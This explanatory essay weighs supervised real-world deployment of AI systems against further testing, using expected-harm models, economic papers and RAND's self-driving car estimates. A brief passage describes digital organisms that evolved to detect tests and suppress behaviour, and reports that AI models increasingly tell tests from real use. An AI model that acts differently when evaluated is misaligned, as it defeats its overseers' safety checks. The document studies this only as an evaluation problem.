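# Does supervised real-world use of new AI systems make them safer than further testing alone?

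## What is compared when a new AI system is allowed into supervised use

Developers test a new artificial intelligence (AI) system before releasing it to the public, using exam questions, simulators and specialists who try to provoke it into dangerous behaviour. The next step can be more testing, general release or a middle course called supervised deployment, in which the system does real work for real people at a limited scale, under the watch of someone who can step in or stop it. The developer usually makes this choice for a chatbot, while a regulator also has a say for a car or a medical device.

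Supervised deployment exposes people to a system that may still have serious faults. It also reveals faults that tests miss, and does so while few people depend on the system, which may spare many others from harm later. It lowers total harm if it prevents more harm than it causes, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Suppose a company has built software that drives a car, and the software has passed all its tests in simulation and on a closed track. The engineers suspect that serious flaws remain, because no test programme covers every junction, storm and badly parked lorry, but they do not know what the flaws are. The regulator can permit supervised deployment now, for example of a hundred cars on public roads with a trained person in each driving seat, or it can restrict the system by keeping it in testing for perhaps another two years. The question is which choice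 leads to fewer deaths and injuries in the long run, counting everyone. The same question arises for a chatbot, a program that advises doctors and a model that can find security holes in software, although the harms and the number of people at risk differ a great deal.

### Testing, supervised deployment and internal use

Controlled testing means any trial in which the organisers intend the system to affect nobody outside the trial. Examples include driving a self-driving car on a closed track and having a chatbot answer questions that researchers wrote for it.

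*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap": results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. In one of its examples, researchers adjusted language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only in deployment. The example does not quite support that conclusion, because researchers found these errors in a study of their own, which shows a weakness in the standard benchmarks more than in testing itself. Better evidence comes from a medical study the report also cites, in which models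 with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. The case for supervised deployment rests on flaws that appear only with real users or that nobody would have thought to test for, since a flaw that a better test would have caught is mainly a reason to write that test.

A system can also behave differently because it is under test. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, recalls a simulated evolution experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to block mutations that made his digital organisms replicate faster. He measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop replicating in response. Bengio and colleagues report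 that current AI models also distinguish tests from real use more often than before. Korzekwa adds that an advanced system could do harm while its developers are still building and testing it, so a test that is meant to be controlled may not be.

Supervised deployment is the use of a system on real tasks, at limited scale, with people or automatic monitors who can intervene or stop it. The limit on scale caps how many people a fault can affect. A safety driver, or a monitor reading a chatbot's output, catches some errors before they hurt anyone. Incident reporting lets engineers learn from the errors that get through. Without it, a trial with careful safety drivers would protect its passengers fairly well but teach the engineers very little. The power to withdraw the system limits how long a newly discovered fault can keep doing damage.

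In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) treats the introduction of any technology with little operating experience as a social experiment, and lists 16 conditions for running one responsibly. Several match the parts just described: monitoring, willingness to stop, containment of risk, and gradual scaling up. The first condition is that people have exhausted other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests. On that view, a supervised trial becomes acceptable only after further testing can reveal little more, and much of the disagreement over any particular system is about whether that point has come.

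Each case needs a check that the developer can withdraw the system, because some forms of release make this impossible. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) after publishing them. Anyone can then run the model without monitoring, so publishing weights is not supervised deployment, even if the first group of users is small. A company that runs the model on its own servers may also find it difficult to withdraw once other businesses have built on it.

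Staged release means giving access to successively larger groups, with a decision before each expansion. According to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google took such a step in September 2026 by giving its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a limited group and withholding it from the public for the time being. If nothing the developer learns from early users could delay access for the next group, the release is only a slow launch.

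Internal use is a developer's own use of a model it has not released. The model does real work, though this use is easy to mistake for testing because the public has no access to the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a customer chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers or change its production systems, whereas an internal research system might be able to do both. Researchers disagree on where to draw the boundary. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) includes any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the public can use the same model. That definition is probably the better guide to where the danger lies. The narrower definition, limited to unreleased models, is more useful for choosing between permitting and restricting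 a model, because a restriction on release can leave the model in full use inside the company.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The underlying difficulty predates modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a "dilemma of control". People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example, retold in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), was the motor car. In 1908 anyone could have altered the car's design and use, but nobody could predict air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see these effects, but so much else has grown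 up around the car that changing it means changing many other things too. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. Supervised deployment follows that advice closely, since its purpose is to learn from use before the technology becomes hard to change. His own example of the car shows the limits of this approach. A supervised trial of a hundred cars in 1908 would have exposed weak brakes and bad steering, but not smog, which takes millions of cars and many years to develop.

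Croy also objects that nobody can judge whether keeping a technology easy to correct is worth the money and time without some forecast of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge had denied that such forecasts are possible early on. Croy replies that they are possible by degrees, and that the advice to keep technology easy to correct is empty without them. This seems right, and it applies to supervised trials. The value of finding a flaw early depends on what the flaw would have done if nobody had found it, so the case for a trial always includes a forecast of what would happen without one.

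### What could follow a restriction

The name for that other world is the counterfactual: what would have happened under the option that the decision-maker did not take. A regulator that permits the hundred cars will see how they perform and will never see the two extra years on the track. A regulator that restricts them has the opposite gap. People who favour restriction often picture the counterfactual as a world in which the system harms nobody, but that is only one of several possibilities:

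- The developer never releases the system. Nobody suffers from its flaws or gains from its use, and whatever people used before carries on.
- The developer releases it later with the same flaws, because the additional tests did not find them or because the developer spent the time on something else.
- The developer releases it later after better testing, which has found and removed some of the flaws.
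- Another developer releases an equivalent system, perhaps with less care.
- The developer uses the system only inside the company.

The alternatives to allowing supervised use can overlap. A company may use a model internally for a year, watch a rival launch something similar, and then release its own model with the flaws intact. People who want to restrict a system mostly hope that it will never be released or that it will be better when it is. Those who want to permit it tend to expect that the flawed system, or one like it, will be released anyway. Much of the argument is therefore about how likely each outcome is. A simple model of expected harm can make these likelihoods explicit, but in practice a regulator may have to decide without them.

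For the most capable AI models, purely internal use has become a serious prospect. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants clearly addressed this question. Ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and four expected public release, though these were guesses about the future. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) describes debates at the two companies, which make the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, and draws on more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed. Some people there want to stop releasing the strongest models and reserve them for internal use, while others question whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company has a commercial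 interest in saying so, but a model with access to a company's servers can do damage without being released.

The weight each future deserves depends on the system. A transport regulator can keep a car off a country's roads for as long as it likes, so it controls when the car is released there. A government that holds back one company's language model cannot control when a foreign rival releases its own.

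### The effects to count

A fair comparison adds up the same effects under both options.

Harm during the trial is the most visible of the things compared. It includes whatever harm the safety drivers and monitors fail to stop. A smaller trial reduces most of this harm, but it may not reduce harm that nobody can undo or compensate, because a single copy of a model that helps someone make a weapon can be enough to cause it. The total also doesn't show who is harmed. A pedestrian hit by a test car is seldom among the people who will benefit from what the trial teaches, and van de Poel notes that asking everyone affected by a new technology for consent is often impossible. His conditions therefore include protecting vulnerable people and distributing hazards and benefits fairly, and a total of injuries is no substitute for these.

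This must be weighed against the harm that people avoid because the trial finds flaws. Only findings that further testing would have missed or made later count. If another six months on the track would have revealed the same faulty braking, the only gain is that the trial found it earlier. Learning by use means gaining information from using a system, while learning by waiting means gaining it as time passes, for instance because researchers invent better tests. Someone also has to act on what the trial finds, and Bengio and colleagues warn that repairs after deployment disrupt the people who rely on the system.

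A new AI system is compared with the existing alternative, which may also cause harm. Human drivers kill and injure people every day, so a driving system that is far from perfect may still be safer, and delaying it would then lead to more deaths and injuries. For other systems, the alternative is harmless or is another AI model that anyone can already use. When the alternative is another model, the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to that of available systems.

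Delayed benefits are the easiest effect to count twice. If a safer car arrives two years late, the crashes it would have prevented already count as harm from human drivers, so they should not be counted again as a lost benefit. Delayed benefits should include only the system's other benefits, such as giving a blind person a way to get to work.

Finally, the decision affects what other developers do. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors, which is an argument for permitting supervised use. But competitors can also take permission as a sign that a thin test record is good enough, and release their own systems sooner. They may not learn from one company's trial either, since developers keep much of what they know about their systems' safety problems to themselves. It is hard to predict whether the overall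 effect on other developers favors permission, and people on both sides tend to assume the answer that suits them.

### Why a count of harms settles neither claim

To claim that permitting a new AI system is safer than restricting it, or the reverse, is to compare the total harm under each choice. Injuries during a supervised trial are one part of the total for permitting it.

Suppose the hundred cars injure twelve people in their first year. If human drivers covering the same distance on the same roads would have injured fifteen, the trial reduced injuries that year, even without counting what the engineers learned. If human drivers would have injured four, the trial caused eight extra injuries, but it may still have been the safer choice if it exposed a fault that would otherwise have gone into a million cars. If the cars injure nobody, permitting the trial could still have been a mistake.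 A hundred cars may cover too little distance to reveal a rare fault, and a clean record could persuade the regulator to approve the full fleet earlier than it would have after two more years of testing.

Harm from restricting a system is harder to see. Human drivers hit people in the meantime, or another company's customers get hurt, and nobody attributes those injuries to the regulator's decision.

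## A model of the choice between supervised use and further testing

The following example uses invented round numbers. After a developer's initial tests, there is still a 10% chance that its system has a serious flaw. A flawed system does 100 units of harm in full use, where a unit is any fixed amount of harm, such as one injury. In a supervised trial it does 1 unit, because few people use it and someone can step in. More testing would find 30% of serious flaws, and supervised use would find 80%. If a flaw is found, the developer repairs it or abandons the system. A system without a serious flaw does no harm.

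Suppose the regulator permits the trial. One system in ten is flawed and does 1 unit of harm during the trial, which adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units on average. Supervisors miss one flaw in five, and a system with a missed flaw goes on to full use, where it does 100 units of harm. This adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 units on average. The expected harm from permitting the trial, meaning the average over many such decisions, is therefore 2.1 units.

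Now suppose the regulator restricts the system. More testing misses 70% of serious flaws, but a missed flaw hurts people only if the system reaches them. Let p be the probability that the restricted system, or an equivalent one, reaches full use without the lessons of supervised deployment. The expected harm from restricting is then p × 0.1 × 0.7 × 100 = 7p.

The expected harms are equal when 7p = 2.1, so the break-even chance of release anyway is 0.30. A regulator expects less harm from permitting the trial if they think p is above 0.30, and from restricting if they think it is below, so they don't need to estimate p exactly.

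The 10% chance of a flaw does not affect this result. It multiplies the expected harm of both options, so it cancels, and the break-even chance would still be 0.30 if the chance of a flaw were 1% or 50%. In this model, two people who disagree about how likely a system is to have a flaw will disagree about the trial only if they also disagree about p, about how well each method finds flaws, or about how much harm a trial does compared with full use.

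The example also favours restriction by assuming no harm in the cases where release anyway does not happen. That is right if the system never reaches anyone, but the regulator may intend to hold the same supervised trial two years later. If testing and supervision find flaws independently of each other, the expected harm of a trial after the extra testing is 0.07 × 1 + 0.07 × 0.2 × 100 = 1.47 units, and the break-even chance drops to about 0.11. If the extra tests find only flaws that the trial would have found anyway, the expected harm of the later trial is 2.07 units, almost the same as holding it now, and almost any chance of release anyway makes permitting the better choice. So restricting does well in this model mainly when it keeps a system out of use for good, or when the extra tests can find flaws that a trial cannot.

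### Changing the numbers

| Change to the example | Cost of permitting | Cost of restricting | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.1 | 7p | 0.30 |
| More testing finds 60% of flaws | 2.1 | 4p | about 0.53 |
| Supervised use finds only 30% of flaws | 7.1 | 7p | none, since permitting never wins |
| Any real use of a flawed system carries a 1% chance of unrecoverable harm of 10,000 units | 12.1 | 14p | about 0.86 |
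| The same, but a trial carries only a hundredth of that chance | 4.2 | 14p | 0.30 |

Supervised use is harder to justify when further testing finds more flaws. If testing finds 60% of flaws, a system that is restricted to testing but reaches the public anyway is less likely to be flawed. Permitting supervised use is then the better choice only if a restricted system is more likely than not to be released anyway.

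If supervised use finds only 30% of flaws, it finds no more than further testing would. The expected harm from permitting is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 100 = 7.1, while the expected harm from restricting is at most 7, even if the system is certain to be released anyway. A trial without incident reports could easily find this few flaws. In general, permitting can be the better choice for some value of p only if the additional flaws that supervised use finds would have done more harm than the trial does. The original example easily meets this condition, since those flaws would have done 50 units of harm and the trial does 1.

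Unrecoverable harm changes the result most. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 units adds 100 units to the expected loss from real use of a flawed system, however few people take part. The expected loss from permitting supervised use is 0.1 × (1 + 100) for the trial plus 2 for the flaws that supervisors miss, or 12.1. The expected loss from restricting it is p × 0.1 × 0.7 × 200 = 14p. This calculation counts the 1% chance once, when the flawed system first reaches real users. If the move from the trial to full use brings another 1% chance, the expected loss from permitting rises to about 14.1, which is higher than that from restricting for every value of p.

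But if the trial is a hundredth of the size of full use and carries a hundredth of the chance of disaster, every loss doubles and the break-even chance returns to 0.30. The severity of the worst case therefore matters less here than whether a small trial makes it less likely. Limiting the number of cars on the road probably reduces the chance of the worst crash, but limiting a model to a few hundred users helps much less if one of them steals a copy. The calculation also counts one disaster of 10,000 units as no worse than 10,000 separate injuries, which is inconsistent with some rules for choosing under uncertainty.

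### What counting benefits would change

The model has so far counted no benefit from a sound system. Suppose instead that a sound system prevents accidents, and that delaying it for more testing loses 1 unit of benefit. Since the system has a 90% chance of being sound, the expected loss from restricting it is 7p + 0.9, and the break-even value of p falls to about 0.17. If the delay loses more than about 2.3 units, permitting is the better choice even when the regulator is certain that nobody will release the system. The 10% chance that the system is unsound no longer cancels out, because the expected loss from delay rises with the chance that the system is sound.

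A low value of p also stops being pure good news for restriction, because people may then lose the benefits for good.

Benefits can also be a reason against supervision. Releasing the system to everyone at once has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, which is 7.9 more than holding a trial first. If the trial delays benefits worth more than 7.9 units on average, it is better to skip it.

### The value of information and the value of waiting

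The trial's benefit is what economists call the value of information, the improvement in a decision that comes from knowing more before making it. In the example, if the system is certain to be released anyway, restricting supervised use leads to 7 units of harm and permitting it leads to 2.1. Permitting it is better by 4.9 units because supervised use finds an extra half of the flaws, which prevents 5 units of harm, while the trial itself causes 0.1. Information has no value if it changes nobody's decision. A developer who would launch whatever the trial showed would cause 0.1 units of harm in the trial and then the full 10 afterwards.

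The usual argument for restriction depends on a related idea from environmental economics, the option value of avoiding an irreversible step. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year developed the idea independently. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument using a tract of land that can be preserved or developed in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and at the start of the second period everyone learns how much each use of the land is worth.

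With invented numbers, say that preserving the land in the second period is worth 0, while developing it will turn out to be worth either +10 or −8, each with a 50% chance. The average value of developing is +1. A planner who decides in advance, on averages, would develop and expect to gain 1. A planner who left the land alone and waits for the news develops only in the good case, and expects to gain 5. The difference of 4 is the option value. In symbols, where D and P are the second-period values of developing and preserving and E means the average, it is

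E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

This can never be negative, because choosing after the news is at least as good on average as choosing before it. The result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a planner who cares only about the average outcome has a reason to hold back.

Both versions of the value exist only if there is something to learn. The OECD names three conditions: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Fisher says that postponing has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. In his example, the information arrives in the second period whatever anyone does with the land. Testing a car on a closed track for two more years has an option value only if the engineers learn something in that time, from the track or from progress in testing elsewhere. If the only way to learn is to develop part of the land and see what happens, the argument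 for leaving all of it alone fails.

A supervised trial is similar to developing a corner of the land, but the owner in the land example must develop everything or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions about option value need to change when development can be partial. In more recent economic models of AI, the planner can choose the scale, and the recommended policy depends very heavily on where the learning comes from.

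### Learning by waiting against learning by use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that learning depends only on the passage of time. Their economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether it will, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely. A sector should switch when the extra output from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is that year, how likely it is that the sector could not switch back, and how much the sector would then lose.

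In the model, the best plan is to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and extend adoption slowly at first, then faster. In the model's example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, any disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

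Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the seemingly odd result that a better technology should spread more slowly. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. The result reverses if the damage is small relative to what the technology produces. The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative and based on guesses. The 20%, for example, is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the paper also covers lesser disasters.

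The more important assumption for a decision about supervised use is that people would learn just as much about a technology without using it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But they concede in their conclusion that people may learn from early adoption, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first of two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm equals the share adopted. If adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt either fully or not at all, and full adoption can be right even when the first period has an expected loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI brings a benefit of 1, does damage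 of 5 if it is harmful, and has a 25% chance of being harmful. The first period loses 0.25 on average. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, and 75% of the time it is not, so the planner gains another 1 in the second period. If a future unit counts for 0.9 of a present one, that prospect is worth 0.675, and the plan gains 0.425 on average.

Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes planners' choices less extreme. Someone who would have adopted AI anyway becomes more cautious, since a mistake would be permanent, while a moderate pessimist may adopt a little to learn more. Gans calls the alternative to learning through use "lab learning". He expects it to work when what is being tested behaves the same outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials do, and to work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the system.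 For example, a social media algorithm can look harmless in a short study but still change how its users behave over several years.

Gans supports wide adoption that can be undone, but his model is a poor argument for a small trial. By his rule, a trial at a hundredth of full scale has a 1% chance of exposing a flaw. In the invented example, permitting then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 × 100 = 10 units, more than the loss from restricting can ever be.

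The argument for a small trial depends on the first users revealing more about a system's risks than later ones. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, includes this assumption in its model. A developer can try an algorithm on a limited group, and the chance of learning about its risks is (n/k) raised to the power a, where n is the number of users in the trial, k is the number that would make learning certain, and a is less than 1, so each additional user adds less than the one before. If a is 0.5, a trial with a hundredth of the users needed for certainty has a 10% chance of revealing the risks. To reach the 80% in the invented example, a would have to be about 0.05.

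So 80% is a demanding assumption unless a few thousand users are enough to make learning certain. They are likely to be enough for a common fault, such as a car that brakes late in rain, but unlikely to be enough for a failure that occurs once in a hundred million miles. Guerreiro and colleagues also allow for effects that are misjudged in a trial because their full consequences emerge only later, so a successful trial reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

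In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a regulator first decides whether to allow full release or require a limited trial. After a trial, it decides whether to allow full release or have the algorithm withdrawn. They show that the alternative of taxing developers for the harm they cause, and letting them decide how much to test, fails when developers are more optimistic than everyone else and keep their beliefs to themselves. A developer who is sure that the system is harmless expects to owe almost nothing, so the tax hardly affects its decision, and the regulator can't correct for optimism it can't observe. They cite Anthropic's restriction of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a company choosing a limited release on its own.

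*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a preprint whose author works at a venture investor, models a firm that buys AI systems and chooses between deploying now, running a pilot and waiting. In the model, a pilot beats waiting exactly when the skill the firm gains from it is worth more than the pilot costs. Faster progress in AI can make full deployment today less attractive, because a system installed now may capture only part of the later improvements. The model leaves out harm to anyone outside the firm, so it explains why a company might want a pilot but doesn't address whether a regulator should allow one.

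### A speed limit that adapts

Companies learn from real systems in both ways at once, and a regulator usually doesn't know how much a company has learned. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), by two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, models the two kinds of learning together. In the model, a firm chooses at each date how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The firm learns from both scale and time, for example by going from 100 cars to 1,000 or by running 100 cars for another year. Scale and time can also interact, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for a long time.

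The technology is either good, meaning that more of it is always better for society, or bad, meaning that more is always worse. The firm also wants to expand the technology only if it is good, but it gives gains more weight than losses, perhaps because it keeps most of the profit or because other people bear much of the damage. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, who cannot see the firm's additional information or how heavily it discounts losses.

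The regulator could use any combination of taxes, subsidies and bans, and could base them on the firm's whole history. One simple option is an adaptive speed limit, which caps scale at each date. The firm pays no charge below the cap and may not exceed it. The cap never falls, and the regulator sets each new one using what it has learned by then. Each cap is the scale the regulator would choose for that date if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. For a driving system, this might mean 100 cars in the first year and 1,000 in the second, with the increase going ahead only if the first year revealed no serious fault. A fixed waiting period, which some current proposals for AI models include, is a cruder rule because its end date does not depend on what anyone learns.

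By Theorem 1, no other rule has a better worst case than the speed limit. The worst case is the lowest average outcome for society across every way the firm might be learning and every degree of bias towards gains that the model allows. The proof first shows that if the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the regulator running the technology itself. It then shows that under the speed limit, society does at least that well on average for every firm the model allows.

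This harder half rests on the idea that a firm that stops short of the cap must have a reason. Suppose an expansion would bring society a gain of 10 if the technology is good and a loss of 10 if it is bad, and the firm collects all of the gain but bears a fifth of the loss. Society should want the expansion if the chance that the technology is good exceeds one in two, while the firm wants it if that chance exceeds one in six. If the firm declines, it must have put the chance at one in six or less, so society would have declined too. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend this reasoning to a firm that holds back because it expects more news later. The prohibition has to be absolute because, for any finite tax the regulator chose, a firm with a strong enough taste for gains would pay it and go past the limit.

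Theorem 2 concerns whether the regulator would keep to its own rule. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator can never later find a replacement that does at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst case when the regulator knows neither the firm's learning nor its preferences. Other rules have the same worst case, such as one that charges the firm less as it nears the cap. But the falling charge encourages a firm with worrying private information to continue, and a regulator who reached that point would want to flatten the charge. So a regulator can credibly promise a speed limit even if it cannot bind its successors.

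Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slow scaling also gives people time to write laws or develop safety measures. Their results still hold if a bad technology can become good over time, provided this gets no easier as the technology spreads.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, some of which fit supervised deployment poorly. The model does not allow deployment to be scaled down. That suits published model weights, which nobody can recall, but a regulator can take a hundred test cars off the road. Mistakes do less harm when a step is reversible, so the cap should probably be looser than the model's. The firm's motives in the model are also narrow. A real company may stay below the cap because it has run out of money, in which case its restraint is no evidence about safety. The model also cannot describe a technology that is best at some moderate scale.

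The hardest assumption to meet is that the regulator knows its own learning process. It may not know what the firm knows, but to calculate the caps it must know how much it will learn from another thousand cars and from another year. This is the same information as the 30% and 80% in the invented example, and Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo make a strong argument for the form of the rule, but they leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

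None of these economists' models of regulation includes a rival that the regulator can't control. In them, a technology the regulator holds back is not released, so the only downside of caution is that people lose a benefit or wait for it. In the invented example, the downside is harm from a release that happens anyway. The economists' models therefore suit driving systems better than language models. Foreign rivals in language models can expand freely, so a cap taken straight from the economists' work would probably be too tight.

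## RAND's estimate of what waiting for safer automated vehicles costs

When a regulator keeps a self-driving car in testing, human drivers stay on the road in its place, and more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. RAND, an American nonprofit research institution, produced a much-cited estimate of how many people could die because of such a delay. A year earlier, RAND had calculated that test driving could not show that a car causes few enough deaths to be sold.

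### How many test miles it would take

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used human drivers as their benchmark. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet of automated cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human rate.

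If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. The distance has to be so long that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F).

With F at 1.09 in 100 million, n is about 275 million miles. Human drivers would kill three people on average over that distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years.

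This test assumes that nobody dies, and one death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. A regulator would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving by the hundred cars, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% safer, again with 95% confidence. The same formula gives about 51 billion miles for a fleet that is 10% safer and 215 billion for one that is 5% safer.

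Kalra and Paddock add that the benchmark, the death rate for human drivers, changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. The cars change too, and measuring how each new software version differs in safety from the last takes many more miles of driving.

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rate. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND study, Peter Bishop (2016) of the safety consultancy Adelard argued that the crash rate may be the better measure, since seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from killing anyone. He read from RAND's graph that a hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each could show in a year that they match human drivers on crashes. But that again assumes no crashes, and Google's test fleet had already been in 11, most of them minor, over about 1.3 million miles. Showing a 20%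 improvement in reported crashes takes 65 million miles, or three years of continuous driving for the hundred cars. Bishop's approach therefore looks workable, as long as automated vehicles' crashes are about as deadly as human drivers' crashes. That might not hold if automated vehicles hit pedestrians more often, since seat belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians.

The test miles in these calculations are driven on public roads, almost always with a trained operator ready to take over, so they already come from supervised deployment. A trial of a hundred cars can expose faulty braking within weeks, but it can't establish the death rate, and neither can testing on a closed track. Kalra and Paddock still recommend pilot studies before widespread use, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives.

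### The three policies and the 500 futures

If nobody can prove that a car is safe before many people use it, a regulator has to decide on weaker evidence how safe the car must be. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves compare three policies, which would let consumers buy highly automated cars once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

The comparison rests on a simple model that estimates road deaths in each future year with and without automated cars. Kalra and Groves, in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), list what the user has to supply:

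- how fast total driving would grow without automated cars, and how much safer ordinary cars would become
- when automated cars go on sale, and how widely and quickly people adopt them
- how much extra driving they cause
- how safe they are at first, and how safe they become
- whether cars already sold can receive later improvements

The model calculates how many deaths would follow from a set of assumptions, rather than predicting any of these things. Kalra and Groves ran it on 500 different sets of assumptions.

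In every future Kalra and Groves modeled, the 10% policy led to the fewest deaths over the long term or roughly tied for the fewest. Its advantage over the stricter policies ranged from close to nothing to more than half a million lives. The advantage nearly disappeared only where cars improved quickly without widespread use, which they consider implausible. Over the short term, the 10% policy did better in nearly all the futures, but a stricter policy did better in a few.

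Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reports savings of thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, but it also quotes the RAND study as finding that short-term savings can reach hundreds of thousands. At 37,000 deaths a year, about 555,000 Americans would die on the roads in 15 years. Saving even 100,000 of them would require very fast adoption of cars that were already much safer than human drivers, so the higher short-term figure probably comes from the most extreme scenarios.

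RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of RAND's scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, cover 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers trust these cars more, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

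RAND paid for the work from gifts and its own income. It discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, an automated vehicle company, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the research. Anyone can change the assumptions and rerun the model, which is a better safeguard than the disclosure.

### Robust decision making

Kalra and Groves used robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers did much to develop. Researchers using it test each policy across many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably well in nearly all of them. An ordinary cost-benefit study would give each future a probability and choose the policy with the best average, but nobody had good probabilities for how fast people would buy automated cars or how fast the cars would improve.

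The analyst first chooses the policies and a plausible range for each unknown. A computer then runs every policy through hundreds of combinations of those unknowns and records how much worse it does in each than the best policy for that future. The analyst then looks for what the bad results have in common. If a policy fails only when three unlikely things happen together, decision-makers can judge whether to worry about that combination without agreeing on a forecast. *The Enemy of Good* takes the same approach. It finds that waiting leads to few additional deaths if the vehicles improve rapidly without being used on real roads, and then argues that this is unlikely.

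Early release did at least as well in all 500 futures, but this result isn't a probability. The researchers chose the futures, and many of them differ only in detail, so early release isn't certain to do at least as well in reality. The method also can't reveal a danger that the model leaves out, since it will be missing from all 500 futures.

### Where the saved lives come from

Releasing automated vehicles early could save lives by replacing human drivers sooner, or by making the vehicles improve faster through use. RAND stresses the second effect because its researchers expect the vehicles to learn from the miles they drive. A simplified version of the two example futures can separate these effects.

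In a simplified model where adoption and safety both rise at a steady pace and annual road deaths without automated cars stay constant, early release prevents 21.0 years' worth of road deaths by 2070 and waiting prevents 10.8. Waiting therefore saves about 51% as many lives as early release, close to the 53% in RAND's own figures. RAND's totals are higher mainly because it assumes that travel grows.

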